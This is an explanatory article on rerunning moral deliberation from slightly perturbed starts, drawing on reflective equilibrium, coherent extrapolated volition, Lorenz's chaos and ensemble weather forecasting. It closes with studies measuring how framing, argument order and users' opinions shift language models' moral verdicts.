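# Perturbation experiments on moral reflection: rerunning deliberation from slightly different starts

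## The question and the basic experiment

In a perturbation experiment on moral reflection, a person, a group or a language model works through the same moral question several times, each time with a small, deliberate change to the starting point, such as a different order of arguments or a different wording of a case. Researchers then compare the conclusions. These experiments take their account of careful moral thinking from philosophy, and their vocabulary for what happens to nearby starting points from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which are systems that change over time according to rules.

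A woman with a comfortable salary wants to work out how much of it she owes to strangers, and she has two arguments to read. The first, from the philosopher Peter Singer, is that anyone would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in a pond, and distance makes no moral difference, so she should give as readily to save a child abroad. The second is that obligations grow out of relationships, which is why it would be wrong for a parent to feed other people's children before her own.

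Suppose she reads Singer first. She accepts that she must prevent serious harm whenever she can do so with little sacrifice, and when she reaches the second argument, she treats her family as a limited exception. Now suppose she reads the arguments in the other order, on the same morning and with no memory of the first attempt. She accepts that obligations come from relationships, and the child in the pond now seems like a special case because she is the one standing there. Must her two conclusions match, given that she read the same arguments both times?

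Logic does not require it, because each conclusion may be perfectly consistent. Whether they would match in fact is an empirical question.

### Reflective equilibrium

The standard philosophical account of what she is doing comes from John Rawls (1971). She starts from considered judgements, which are verdicts she reaches when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that fit and explain those verdicts. Where a principle and a verdict clash, she revises one or the other until they all agree. Rawls called that state reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, she reaches a narrow equilibrium by only tidying up the judgements she began with, and a wide one by also considering rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such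 as psychology and economics. Strictly, a wide equilibrium requires her to consider every principle she might plausibly hold, which Rawls doubted anyone could do.

The method leaves the thinker a choice whenever her judgements and principles clash, so two attempts can diverge at that point. Rawls granted that one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that her initial judgements, or the "course of reflection itself", may affect the principles she settles on. He set the matter aside because he took reflective equilibrium to be a kind of psychology that does not presuppose objective moral truths. David Copp (1985) objected that this makes the standard of justification shift whenever the thinker changes her mind. D. W. Haslett (1987) objected that her principles and judgements might fit together in several combinations. Defenders reply that reflection can still leave her beliefs better justified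 than they were, even if a different course of reflection would have led her to other conclusions. That may be right, but it leaves open how often her conclusions would differ, and by how much.

This should depend partly on which version of the method she follows. Catherine Elgin presumes in favour of initial commitments, which ties every attempt to roughly the same judgements. Michael DePaul allows something closer to a conversion, in which the person deliberating becomes convinced by the worldview of a Marx or a Nietzsche and drops much of what she believed before. DePaul's version would probably produce more scatter, but if every conversion led to the same doctrine, the initial differences would disappear.

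There is direct evidence that order matters in the short run. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) found that order and framing affected the judgements of professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. They studied judgements of individual cases, not the conclusions of a long deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a thinker who follows the wide method can read the psychology of order effects and try to correct for them, perhaps successfully. But an early accident could also become permanent. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, an Effective Altruism Forum post on moral reasoning for people who doubt that there are objective moral truths, sketches a model in which a thinker's attachment to her principles strengthens each time she brings them into equilibrium with everything she knows so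 far. In that model, whatever she reads first has a growing advantage.

People use the term "reflective equilibrium" in two ways. Philosophers usually mean a temporary fit between a person's moral principles and judgments, which a new argument can upset. In discussions of AI, it often means a final, stable state that the thinker would reach after considering every moral argument. The second meaning presupposes that such a state exists and that each person has only one. An experimenter can't assume either, but she can record an endpoint, which is the set of moral views someone holds when the deliberation stops, whether or not those views have stopped changing.

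### Acting on the values people would reach

The question matters in practice because some people want a powerful agent to serve the values people would hold after reflection, rather than the ones they hold now. The agent might be an institution that tries to look beyond what its members currently want, but the best-known proposal concerns an AI.

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out what humankind would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest example, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A does not help him. The proposal also covers much larger extrapolations, such as what Fred would want if he had learned new disciplines, thought for years and grown in the ways he hoped to grow.

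Yudkowsky saw that this might not yield one answer, and called the problem spread. You might predictably want a banana tomorrow, predictably not want one, or have a 30% chance of wanting one that depends on something random, unknown or too hard to compute. Only the last case involves spread. Reflection can increase or reduce spread. Someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to be carries that uncertainty into a vast number of other decisions, but someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might find that a nicer version of himself would predictably move to Australia.

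In the proposal, the amount of spread limits what the AI may do. Where spread is significant, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. As spread grows, instructions to act should lose force faster than warnings not to act. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should call a programmer or shut down. Yudkowsky conceded that enough spread would defeat the proposal, because nobody could then speak of what humanity wanted. But he thought a population might be more predictable than its members. For example, the AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition, but much less sure about any one person.

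So the proposal does not assume that reflection converges. In a later statement of it, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI acts only to the extent that most people, after extrapolation, would predictably want the same things. How much reflection would lead people to agree is an open empirical question, and the AI might do a great deal or very little depending on the answer.

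A related hope is that if an AI, or the people who oversee it, start out with slightly distorted values, further reflection could correct the distortion, as a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom. This works only if the error is within the range that reflection can correct, and that range may be wide for some kinds of error and narrow for others. For example, a thinker could recover from a mistaken belief about which animals feel pain but never from a settled dislike of hearing opposing arguments.

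People on online forums about AI and ethics have pointed out that nobody knows whether a given person's moral judgements would ever settle into a stable and coherent set, however long she reflected. She might have several possible equilibria, depending on the order in which she considered the arguments, or none, if her conclusions kept moving from one view to another as she revisited those arguments.

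If that is how reflection behaves, the phrase "what she would value after reflection" may not pick anything out. *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* uses the term under-defined for the values of someone who would confidently adopt very different views after subtly different versions of an ideal reflection. Under-definedness comes in degrees. The post imagines testing for it with simulated copies of oneself: one copy might discover Derek Parfit or Peter Singer before the blog LessWrong, and another might come to them afterwards. (Some philosophers doubt that even unanimous copies would have any authority over the original, which is a separate dispute.)

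For experiments without copies, one suggestion from the same forum discussions is to hold moral reflection retreats. The organisers would state their hypotheses in advance, survey the participants in detail, run the retreat, and check whether clusters in the baseline answers correlate with the conclusions people reached. This seems worth doing, but it would answer a somewhat different question, because two people can give identical survey answers and still differ in many ways that the survey left out. If they ended far apart, the organisers could not tell whether reflection had magnified small differences or the differences had been large all along. Participants will also influence each other during the retreat, which will account for some of their agreement.

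### The four steps

A better test needs the same thinker to start the deliberation again. A reflection run is one complete deliberation by a person, a group or a model, from a set starting point to a recorded conclusion. The basic experiment goes as follows.

1. Fix a start. The researcher writes down what the run begins from: the question, the initial judgements, the arguments and their order, and the rule for stopping.
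2. Make exact reruns, which repeat the run with nothing deliberately changed. They will usually differ a little anyway, since people's attention varies and language models normally choose their words partly at random. The spread that remains among exact reruns is the noise floor.
3. Make perturbed runs. A perturbation is a deliberate small change to the start or the conditions. Swapping Singer's argument with the argument from relationships is one.
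4. Compare the spread of the perturbed runs with the noise floor, at several stages along the way and again at the endpoints.

Spread has a narrower meaning here than it had for Yudkowsky, who meant the unpredictability of an extrapolation. In the experiment it is the average distance between runs at the same stage, or between their endpoints. Write x_i(t) for the views in run i after t steps of deliberation, and d for the distance between two sets of views. With n runs,

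spread(t) = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × Σ d(x_i(t), x_j(t)),

where the sum covers every pair of runs once. The growth rate is the slope of the logarithm of spread against the length of deliberation. It is positive while runs separate and negative while they close up.

Suppose the woman's endpoint is the percentage of her income she decides to give away, and distance is the difference in percentage points. Three exact reruns end at 20, 22 and 27. The distances between them are 2, 5 and 7, and their average, about 4.7 points, is the noise floor. Three perturbed runs, each with a different small change, end at 5, 20 and 41. Those distances are 15, 21 and 36, which average 24. With only three runs of each kind, the gap between the averages could be luck, but a gap that size across many runs would mean that small changes to the start affect where she ends up.

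The perturbed runs' spread of 24 points would have told the researcher very little alone, because exact reruns might have scattered just as widely. A small spread can also mislead. If every perturbed run contains the same change, and the change moves the answer by the same amount each time, the perturbed runs might end at 40, 42 and 47. Their spread is 4.7 points, the same as the noise floor, even though the change has roughly doubled the amount given. The researcher therefore needs the distances between the perturbed runs and the exact reruns, as well as the distances within each set.

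Nobody can carry out the second step on a person. The woman remembers the first run, and it has changed her. Researchers can randomly assign many people to one order or the other and compare the two groups, but this shows only the average effect of order, not how any one person's second run would have gone. A language model can start again from the same text with no memory of the earlier attempt. However, the experiment then measures the model's reflection, and researchers need separate evidence on whether people reflect in a similar way.

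### Four possible results

The simplest result is that all the runs end in the same place, and the spread of the perturbed runs shrinks until it is no larger than the noise floor. In dynamical systems terms, the runs share an attractor, which is a state or set of states that runs from many nearby starts move to and stay in. The attractor's basin is the set of all starting points from which runs reach it, like the sides of the marble's bowl. Such agreement would support speaking of what the woman would conclude, but there could still be a second basin further away. Runs can also agree for uninteresting reasons, as when a language model ends every moral discussion by recommending a balance between the two sides.

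There may instead be several attractors. Some runs end with the view that she owes strangers a great deal, others with the view that she owes them little, and few end in between. A small change to a start well inside a basin doesn't affect which attractor the run reaches, but two almost identical starts on either side of a boundary lead to different attractors. The average distance between endpoints is a poor measure of this grouping. If half of a large number of runs end at one point on a scale and half at another point one unit away, the average distance is about 0.5, the same as for runs scattered evenly over 1.5 units. The researcher has to look at the endpoints themselves to see whether they form groups.

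In undirected drift, nothing draws the runs toward any particular view. Each new example or stray thought shifts the woman's views a little, the shifts accumulate, and the runs slowly diverge. Exact reruns diverge at about the same pace as perturbed ones, because the deliberate change at the start is only one of many arbitrary influences. Copp's complaint about a drifting standard would apply fully here, whereas Haslett's complaint fits the case of several attractors.

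Chaos, in the technical sense, is bounded deterministic change in which tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially until they are as large as the system allows. If a researcher could switch off every source of randomness, reruns of a chaotic reflector from the same start would be identical, but a run with one changed adjective would end up somewhere unrelated. With the randomness off, drift caused by random accidents would disappear. With it on, chaos and random drift are harder to tell apart, because a chaotic system also amplifies each random disturbance, so even reruns from the same start diverge.

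Real reflection could mix these. The woman's runs might all agree that torturing people for fun is wrong but split into two groups over charity. Wandering endlessly among basins is also a mixture, because a run left alone inside a basin by definition goes to that basin's attractor. It leaves only if something pushes it out, such as an old argument that strikes her differently on a second reading.

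No published study seems to have carried out all four steps on long moral reflection, so the available evidence comes from simulations and from deliberation experiments with people. Researchers can restart a simulated reasoner as often as they like, but its moral outlook may consist of a few sentences and some rules for revising them. People have real moral views, but each person can deliberate about a question for the first time only once.

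## Ensemble weather forecasting as a template

The atmosphere, like a person, goes through each episode only once. Forecasters can't rerun last Tuesday with slightly warmer air over the Atlantic, so they rerun a computer model instead. They start it many times from slightly different estimates of today's weather and see how far the forecasts separate. The practice goes back to an accident at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and two of the largest forecast centres have used it routinely since 1992. This makes weather forecasting a natural place to look for methods for rerunning moral deliberation.

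### Lorenz's restart

In the late 1950s the meteorologist Edward Lorenz wanted to test a claim that linear formulas could forecast weather as well as any other method. A linear formula might predict tomorrow's temperature in New York as a weighted sum of today's temperature in Chicago and other readings. Lorenz planned to generate artificial weather from nonlinear equations and see how well linear formulas predicted it. He needed weather that never repeated, because anyone can predict a repeating pattern by copying the previous cycle. After many failures he found a suitable model with twelve variables.

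In *The Essence of Chaos*, Lorenz (1993) describes rerunning part of a computer weather simulation to examine it more closely. He restarted it from numbers the computer had printed earlier, which were rounded to three decimal places. The new run matched the original at first, then differed by one unit in the last decimal place, then by several. The differences doubled about every four simulated days, and within about two simulated months the two runs bore no resemblance to each other.

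Rounding to three decimal places introduces an error of at most 0.0005, which grows to about 1 after eleven doublings. At four days per doubling, this takes 44 days, which is consistent with Lorenz's rerun ceasing to resemble the original weather in the second month. A restart from the unrounded numbers would have reproduced the first run exactly, so the noise floor was zero and the rounding caused all of the separation.

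*Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow* (Lorenz, 1963) gave a simpler example and a general argument about deterministic systems whose states stay within fixed bounds. Such a system must eventually come back very close to a state it has been in before. If small differences always stayed small, the system would then nearly repeat what it did after the first visit, and would go on nearly repeating itself forever. So a system that has settled into its long-run behaviour and never even approximately repeats itself must be unstable, meaning that some tiny differences in its state grow large.

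The example is a model of a fluid layer heated from below, with three variables:

dX/dt = −10X + 10Y

dY/dt = −XZ + 28X − Y

dZ/dt = XY − (8/3)Z

X is the strength of the circulation, Y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and Z measures how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. The fluid can circulate in either direction. In Lorenz's solution, it oscillated more and more strongly around a steady flow in one direction, then reversed, and kept reversing at irregular intervals.

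Lorenz noticed that each peak in Z almost exactly determined the next one. He idealised the relation as a rule for numbers between 0 and 1: double the number if it is below one half, and otherwise double its distance from 1. Starting from 0.200, the rule gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Starting from 0.201, it gives 0.402, 0.804, 0.392, 0.784, 0.432, 0.864, 0.272. The gap between the two sequences doubles at every step, growing from 0.001 to 0.128 after seven steps. Lorenz cautioned that he had not proved his conclusions about the fluid model itself, since they rested on a finite stretch of computed output.

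Lorenz also found that runs from quite different starts soon reached the same thin set of states, now called the Lorenz attractor. In one typical circuit, the volume of any small cloud of starting points shrinks to 0.00007 of what it was, while the cloud stretches along the attractor and its points move apart. The runs therefore all converge on one attractor but are in different states at any given moment. Moral reflection could behave like this too. A woman deciding how much to give to charity might always settle between 10% and 30% of her income, with the exact figure depending on which article she read first.

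### Growth and saturation

The Lyapunov exponent measures how quickly nearby runs separate. If d(0) is a very small initial distance between two runs and d(t) is the distance after time t, then

d(t) = d(0)e^(λt),

where λ is the exponent. Strictly, it is an average over a long run, in the limit of ever smaller initial distances. A system has as many exponents as it has variables, and the largest normally dominates. When λ is positive, runs separate and the distance doubles every ln 2/λ units of time. Lorenz's four-day doubling corresponds to λ ≈ 0.17 per day. As long as all the distances are small, the growth rate of spread in a perturbation experiment estimates the same quantity.

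The formula can't hold forever, because the system is bounded. Two forecasts for the same date can't differ by more than two possible weather maps for that season can. Once they differ by as much as two maps picked at random from the record, no effect of their common start remains and the average distance stops growing, which is called saturation.

Suppose, for illustration, that the initial error is one thousandth of the maximum and doubles every 1.5 days. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so it reaches the maximum in about 15 days. If better instruments halve the initial error, it needs one more doubling to reach the maximum, which adds only 1.5 days. To gain another 15 days, forecasters would have to make the initial error about a thousand times smaller.

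In practice growth slows down before it stops. A simple model of this is

d′(t) = λd(1 − d/D),

where d′ is the rate of change and D is the maximum. With the same numbers, the error is half of D at day 15 and 90% of D just before day 20. A researcher who first compares two runs at day 20 would find almost no growth and might take them for stable.

Estimates of how long atmospheric errors take to double have fallen as models have become more detailed. Lorenz reports that experiments suggested five days in the mid-1960s, about three by 1970 and about two by the early 1980s. The two-day figure applies only to features the size of a storm system. Errors in smaller features grow much faster, since a single thunderstorm can double in strength within an hour, and Lorenz estimated that resolving thunderstorms would extend useful forecasts by only a few hours. Some other features are predictable much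 further ahead. High above the equator, the winds alternate between easterly and westerly about every year, and forecasters can often predict them a cycle or two ahead. Calling the weather "chaotic" therefore hides how much predictability varies among its features, and the same is probably true of a person's moral outlook.

Early growth in the difference between two runs can also mislead. Motter and Campbell (2013), in *Chaos at fifty*, describe a heavily damped pendulum driven by a regular push, which always ends up rotating either clockwise or anticlockwise. Neither final motion is chaotic, but the boundary between the starting states that lead to each one is, and runs that start near it behave chaotically for a while. Two such runs can separate quickly and then settle into the same rotation.

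### Building an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same period. It contains a control run, which starts from the best estimate of the current weather, and members, which start from that estimate plus small perturbations.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the best-known ensembles. According to its *IFS Documentation* (2026), the version in use since 12 May 2026 runs a control and 50 perturbed members twice a day, forecasting 15 days ahead on a grid with a spacing of about 9 kilometres. Once a day it also runs a control and 100 members for 46 days on a coarser grid. ECMWF used to run a separate high-resolution forecast, but by the previous version this had become identical to the control, and *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) announced that the centre would produce only one of them.

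ECMWF perturbs its forecasts in three ways. It repeats its estimate of the present weather 50 times, adding random noise to the observations in proportion to their known errors. To these starting estimates it adds patterns that it expects to grow quickly. During each run, it also randomly adjusts 27 uncertain elements in the model's treatment of clouds, radiation, turbulence and similar processes.

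Purely random starting perturbations would be simpler, but they would fall mostly in directions where they don't grow. If a system can vary in a thousand independent directions and perturbations grow in only three, a random perturbation puts on average 0.3% of its squared size into those three. ECMWF's model has about a billion directions, and its ensemble has 50 members. If the members of a randomly perturbed ensemble stayed close together, forecasters couldn't tell whether the weather was predictable that day or the perturbations had missed the directions in which they would grow.

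ECMWF therefore uses singular vectors, which are the perturbations that grow most over a chosen period. Let x be a small perturbation and Mx what it becomes 48 hours later, where M is a linear approximation to the model. The leading singular vector is the x that maximises

|Mx|² / |x|²,

with size measured by energy. The second is the fastest-growing perturbation at right angles to the first, and so on. ECMWF computes 50 for each hemisphere outside the tropics and five for each of up to six tropical areas, and gives every member its own random combination. The period of 48 hours is a compromise. According to a talk abstract from the Max Planck Institute for the Physics of Complex Systems, it is short enough for the linear approximation to be useful and about as long as errors typically take to double.

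Some evidence suggests that choosing perturbations with singular vectors works better than random sampling. ECMWF cites a case in which singular vectors captured a major change in the circulation pattern that random perturbations missed. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, when a small singular-vector ensemble had little spread, a much larger random ensemble reliably had little spread too.

Zoltan Toth and Eugenia Kalnay developed another method, breeding, for the American forecasting service. The forecaster adds a small random perturbation to the control, runs the control and the perturbed version forward for a few hours, and takes the difference between them. She shrinks that difference to the original size, adds it to the next estimate of the weather, and repeats the process. Directions that grow quickly make up more of the difference with each cycle and dominate it after several.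 The resulting differences, called bred vectors, represent errors that have recently been growing, whereas singular vectors represent errors that are about to grow. Breeding needs only forward runs of the model and a way to rescale differences.

ECMWF now runs a machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, alongside its physics-based one. AIFS ENS learned to forecast from decades of past weather. According to ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, the version that went live on 12 May 2026 runs 51 members four times a day, each forecasting 15 days ahead on a grid of about 31 kilometres. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* how the first version produced different members. The model injects random noise into its own calculations, so each random seed gives a different forecast. Its members also started from perturbed weather, as in the physics-based ensemble. The control started from unperturbed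 weather but still contained the injected noise, so a second control run with another seed would have given a different forecast.

### Checking spread against error

A wide ensemble is useful only if it indicates that large errors are likely. Forecasters usually measure spread as the standard deviation of the members, and they compare it with the error of the ensemble average once the weather has arrived. In a reliable ensemble, the real weather behaves like one more member, so over many forecasts the average squared error should equal the average variance of the members, apart from a small correction for ensemble size (2% with 50 members). Forecasters can also group days by spread and check that errors were larger on days with more spread. A single day is weak evidence, because the average of a wide ensemble can be accurate by luck.

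Lang and Magnusson report that the first version of AIFS ENS failed this test for a range of variables above the surface, because its spread was larger than its error. For temperatures about a kilometre and a half up, ECMWF found that the spread was too large between days 2 and 8. Lang and Magnusson think the starting perturbations were probably too large. ECMWF had set their size for its physics-based ensemble, which had larger errors than the machine-learned forecasts.

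The rank histogram is a similar check that doesn't use averages. Each day, the forecaster sorts the members' predictions of, say, the temperature in Paris and notes where the observed temperature falls among them. With nine members, there are ten slots, including one below the lowest prediction and one above the highest. Over 200 days, the observation should fall in each slot about 20 times if the ensemble is reliable. If it falls in the two outer slots 100 times instead of 40, the ensemble is too narrow. Too many observations in the middle slots suggest that the ensemble is too wide, and too many at one end suggest that its predictions are consistently too warm or too cold.

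A poor ensemble can also produce a flat histogram. Opposite errors in summer and winter can cancel out. An ensemble drawn at random from past weather for the forecast date would produce a flat histogram too, but it wouldn't help predict how tomorrow will differ from the usual weather for that date.

### What carries over to moral reflection

A researcher who reruns moral deliberation can use a control run, as forecasters do, that starts from the unperturbed case. A language model that samples its words can give different results from the same start, as AIFS ENS can, so she needs several control runs.

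She can also use perturbations of several sizes, as forecasters do, although it is much harder to tell which changes are slight for a moral argument than for a temperature. Comparing sizes helps to distinguish the possible results. Under chaos, halving the initial change should delay the separation by one doubling time, as in the 15-day example. If the woman's deliberation doubled small differences with every two arguments she read, halving the change would delay the split by about two arguments. With two stable attractors and a smooth boundary between their basins, halving the change should roughly halve the share of runs that end on the other side. The share would fall more slowly if the boundary were as intricate as the pendulum's. If random disturbances along the way cause most of the spread, making an already small change smaller should have almost no effect.

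The search for fast-growing directions is also worth copying. A researcher could try hundreds of small changes in short deliberations, then use the ones that separate the runs most in the long deliberations. This would guard against declaring a reasoner stable after testing only changes that could not have mattered. But changes selected this way would probably move the conclusions further than ordinary accidental differences would. ECMWF also includes perturbations based on real observation errors and can adjust their size when the spread turns out wrong. The researcher would need a second set of runs with more ordinary changes, and should report the two sets separately.

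A forecaster who predicts rain for Saturday finds out on Saturday whether the forecast was right. But if 50 runs of a moral deliberation agree that a woman should give away a fifth of her income, no later observation will show whether they were right. The runs could agree because the answer is sound or because they all share a mistake, and their spread would be equally narrow either way.

A more modest verification is possible if the aim is to predict what people would conclude. For each of several hundred people, a language model could simulate 50 reflections from that person's starting views. The person would then reflect, and the researcher would record where the real endpoint fell among the simulated ones. The resulting rank histogram would test the simulation as a forecast of human reflection, but not whether anyone's conclusion was correct. Weather models give a reason to expect the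 simulated endpoints to be too close together. Lorenz notes that two forecasts from ECMWF's model regularly diverged from each other more slowly than either did from the real weather, because both contained the model's errors. Reruns of one language model would also share its peculiarities.

The state of a deliberation is also harder to measure than the state of the atmosphere. Meteorologists lack complete observations, but they know roughly which quantities they are missing. Nobody has a list of the half-remembered examples and unspoken loyalties that make up part of a person's moral outlook. Because a questionnaire leaves so much out, two different sets of recorded opinions can evolve into exactly the same one, which two different states in Lorenz's equations can never do. A language model's text is fully recorded, but the researcher still has to infer the moral view from it.

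Finally, text changes in discrete steps. No edit is smaller than a single character, so the limit of ever smaller differences that defines the Lyapunov exponent can't be taken. Discreteness alone need not rule out a useful measurement. Lorenz's computer could hold only finitely many numbers, so every run on it had to repeat eventually, but he ignored this because the number of possible states was so much larger than the number of steps he would ever take. With text, the size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. Replacing "must" with "need not" reverses an argument, while replacing "big" with "large" may leave every later word of a deterministic run unchanged, in which case the distance between the runs is zero throughout and its logarithm is undefined. A researcher can still average the distances over many edits and measure how quickly that average grows over a limited number of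 steps, as researchers rerunning committees of language models have done with a growth index. The result may change with the choice of edits or the length of deliberation.

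## Which changes count as slight

Suppose the woman deciding how much to give away reads her two arguments in the opposite order, or in a larger typeface, or with her sister beside her saying that charity is a waste of money. Each change might seem slight, but few people would call her unstable if only her sister's remark altered the amount she gave, while it would be alarming if the typeface did. A researcher therefore has to decide what "slight" means before the runs begin. The word has at least three meanings, and a change can be slight in one sense but not in the others.

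### Three meanings of "slight"

A change may be slight in the sense that it alters few words. Counting them is easy and requires no moral judgement, but a small edit can change the meaning, as when "must" becomes "need not". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) describes a man whose girlfriend gets severely anxious from caffeine. He asked whether he had been wrong to question her request for a cup of Earl Grey, and three of four language models blamed nobody. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", so that he was defending himself instead of asking for an opinion, and all three switched to blaming him.

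A change may also be irrelevant by the deliberator's own standards, meaning that she would agree, on reflection, that it shouldn't affect her answer. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, used this meaning when they looked for the influence of factors they assumed philosophers would not endorse as legitimate. A researcher could ask the deliberator instead of assuming. If the woman says beforehand that reading Singer second would be no reason to give a different amount, then changing the order is slight for her, even though swapping two long articles moves every word.

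Finally, a change may count as slight because it has little effect on the first answer. Choosing perturbations this way makes the test circular, though it seems to copy dynamical systems, where runs have to start close together. Suppose a researcher tries 100 edits on a language model. Twenty change its first answer, so she discards them as not slight. Of the other 80, four change its answer later on. She reports that slight changes altered the conclusion 5% of the time, but the figure for all 100 edits was 24%, assuming the early changes lasted. If the deliberation had only one step, the first answer would also be the last, and she would report 0% for any reasoner.

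The same rule can also create the appearance of growth. First answers are noisy, and some edits will pass only because two answers happened to coincide. The later answers in those runs will tend to lie further apart even if nothing has magnified the difference between them. The researcher should record the effect on the first answer, because it is the first measurement of spread, but she shouldn't use it to decide which edits to keep. (Forecasters who search for fast-growing perturbations also select by early effects, but they keep the changes with the largest ones.)

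### The candidates in order

The changes below are ordered by how good a case someone could make that they ought to matter, from those with no moral content to those that alter the moral starting point. This order is not a prediction of how large their effects will be.

| Change | Example | What divergence would show |
|---|---|---|
| New random seed | Same text, different random choices of words | The conclusion depends on chance. This is the noise floor. |
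| Formatting | Bullet points instead of paragraphs | Layout affects the conclusion, though nobody would offer it as a reason. |
| Paraphrase | "A drowning child" becomes "a child who is drowning" | Wording affects the conclusion, provided the meaning really is the same. |
| Order of considerations | The argument from relationships comes before Singer's | The route matters, even though both runs cover the same arguments. |
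| Narrator's point of view | "I walked past the pond" becomes "she walked past the pond" | Either a bias about narrators or a reasonable inference from who is speaking. |
| A companion's stated opinion | A friend says she would give less | Either deference or reasonable respect for another person's judgement. |
| A new relevant argument | Evidence that the charity achieves very little | Ordinary responsiveness to reasons. A lack of divergence would be the worrying result. |
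| A changed initial commitment | She starts out convinced that distance matters morally | The conclusion depends on the views she began with. |

Most people would probably accept that the first four changes shouldn't affect a moral conclusion. The 20 reworded scenarios that Shimao and colleagues gave to committees of language models are paraphrases. Changes to the point of view or to a companion's opinion are open to dispute, and the last two changes aren't slight by any reasonable standard. A changed commitment is still worth testing, because agreement after a large change would be much stronger evidence of a wide basin than agreement after a small one. Divergence after a large change would be less surprising, especially on accounts like Elgin's.

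### Rewritten dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested several of these changes on the same 2,939 posts from early 2025, taken from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each post in eleven ways, and four other models judged every version. The possible verdicts were that the narrator was at fault, the other party was, everyone was, nobody was, or the post gave too little information to decide. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the one the same model gave most often in three runs on the original post.

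The surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, such as a remark about the weather. The point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's slang. The persuasion edits added a short cue, such as the narrator's self-criticism or a report of what friends thought.

| Model | Three exact reruns not unanimous | Flips after surface edits | Flips after point-of-view edits | Flips after persuasion edits |
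|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% |

Surface edits probably had a small effect of their own, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the edits had no more effect than the models' own inconsistency. Their noise floor is the share of posts on which three exact reruns were not unanimous, whereas a flip is a single new verdict that differs from the majority of three. One more exact rerun would differ from that majority less often than three reruns would disagree. If a model's verdicts vary between only two options, the extra rerun would differ a third to two thirds as often, which puts the comparable noise floor at roughly 3% to 6%. Even by the published figures, GPT-4.1 flipped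 more often than its noise floor.

The point-of-view changes had a much larger effect, though the name is a little misleading. Third-person versions flipped 27.3% of verdicts. The other rewrite kept the narrator's "I" but changed the forum's customary question to "Am I at fault?", and it still flipped 21.3%. Most of the effect therefore doesn't seem to require a change of narrator. The forum's style may lead a model to reproduce the forum's typical verdicts, which usually favour the narrator.

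Verdicts flipped most often on the posts where they had already varied between exact reruns. Verdicts that blamed everyone or nobody flipped 2.7 times as often, on average, as verdicts that blamed one side. This would be expected if those posts lay near a boundary between two verdicts. But the models reached each verdict in a single step, so the study can't show whether further reflection would make the answers converge again.

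Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied how they asked for a verdict, which they call the protocol. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, which holds a model's standing instructions, changed 22.5% of verdicts, and 39% of GPT-4.1's. When the researchers gave no instructions and sorted the free-form replies into verdicts afterwards, 55% changed.

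They conclude that protocol matters more than anything else they varied. But the comparison is uneven. The sample for these tests had equal numbers of four verdicts, so the most stable one, that the other party was at fault, made up only a quarter of it, compared with about 56% of verdicts in the main study. A higher flip rate was therefore likely anyway. The 55% figure also includes errors in sorting the replies, since two human annotators agreed on only 66% of them. And asking for advice is a different task from asking for a ruling. The effect of moving the instructions is harder to justify, because nobody would give an instruction's location as a moral reason.

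Four models that write out their reasoning before answering still flipped 19.4% of verdicts in the protocol tests. The models whose reasoning the researchers could read were more likely to recheck their conclusions on posts with the least stable verdicts, probably because those posts were harder.

### Order and opinion in short conversations

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, studied how the order of considerations and a companion's opinion affect newer models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro). They used 200 dilemmas, half about people's everyday lives and half about situations an AI agent might face. In one, a volunteer on a small budget can buy plenty of cheap supplies for a charity event, but they come from sweatshops.

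A simulated user described each dilemma, gave one consideration for acting and one against, and asked what to do. The researchers varied the order of the two considerations and whether they arrived in one message or two. In some conversations the user also stated an opinion for or against the action. In some conversations the user added a relevant new constraint or an irrelevant remark, sometimes in capital letters. The combinations gave 60 conversations for each dilemma and model, or 48,000 in all. Another language model scored the final advice from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it).

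Reversing the order of the two considerations changed whether the model advised for or against the action in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting them across two messages instead of one changed the advice in 10–24%. On average, each of the four models favoured the second consideration, but this tendency was statistically significant only when the considerations came in separate messages. In those conversations the model responded to one consideration before receiving the other, which is closer to how people encounter arguments over days or weeks.

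Three of the models also moved towards the user's stated opinion, by up to 0.13 points on average, or 6.5% of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant shift. The advice on some individual cases moved much more, by as much as 1.5 points. Irrelevant remarks shifted the advice by at most 0.03 points on average.

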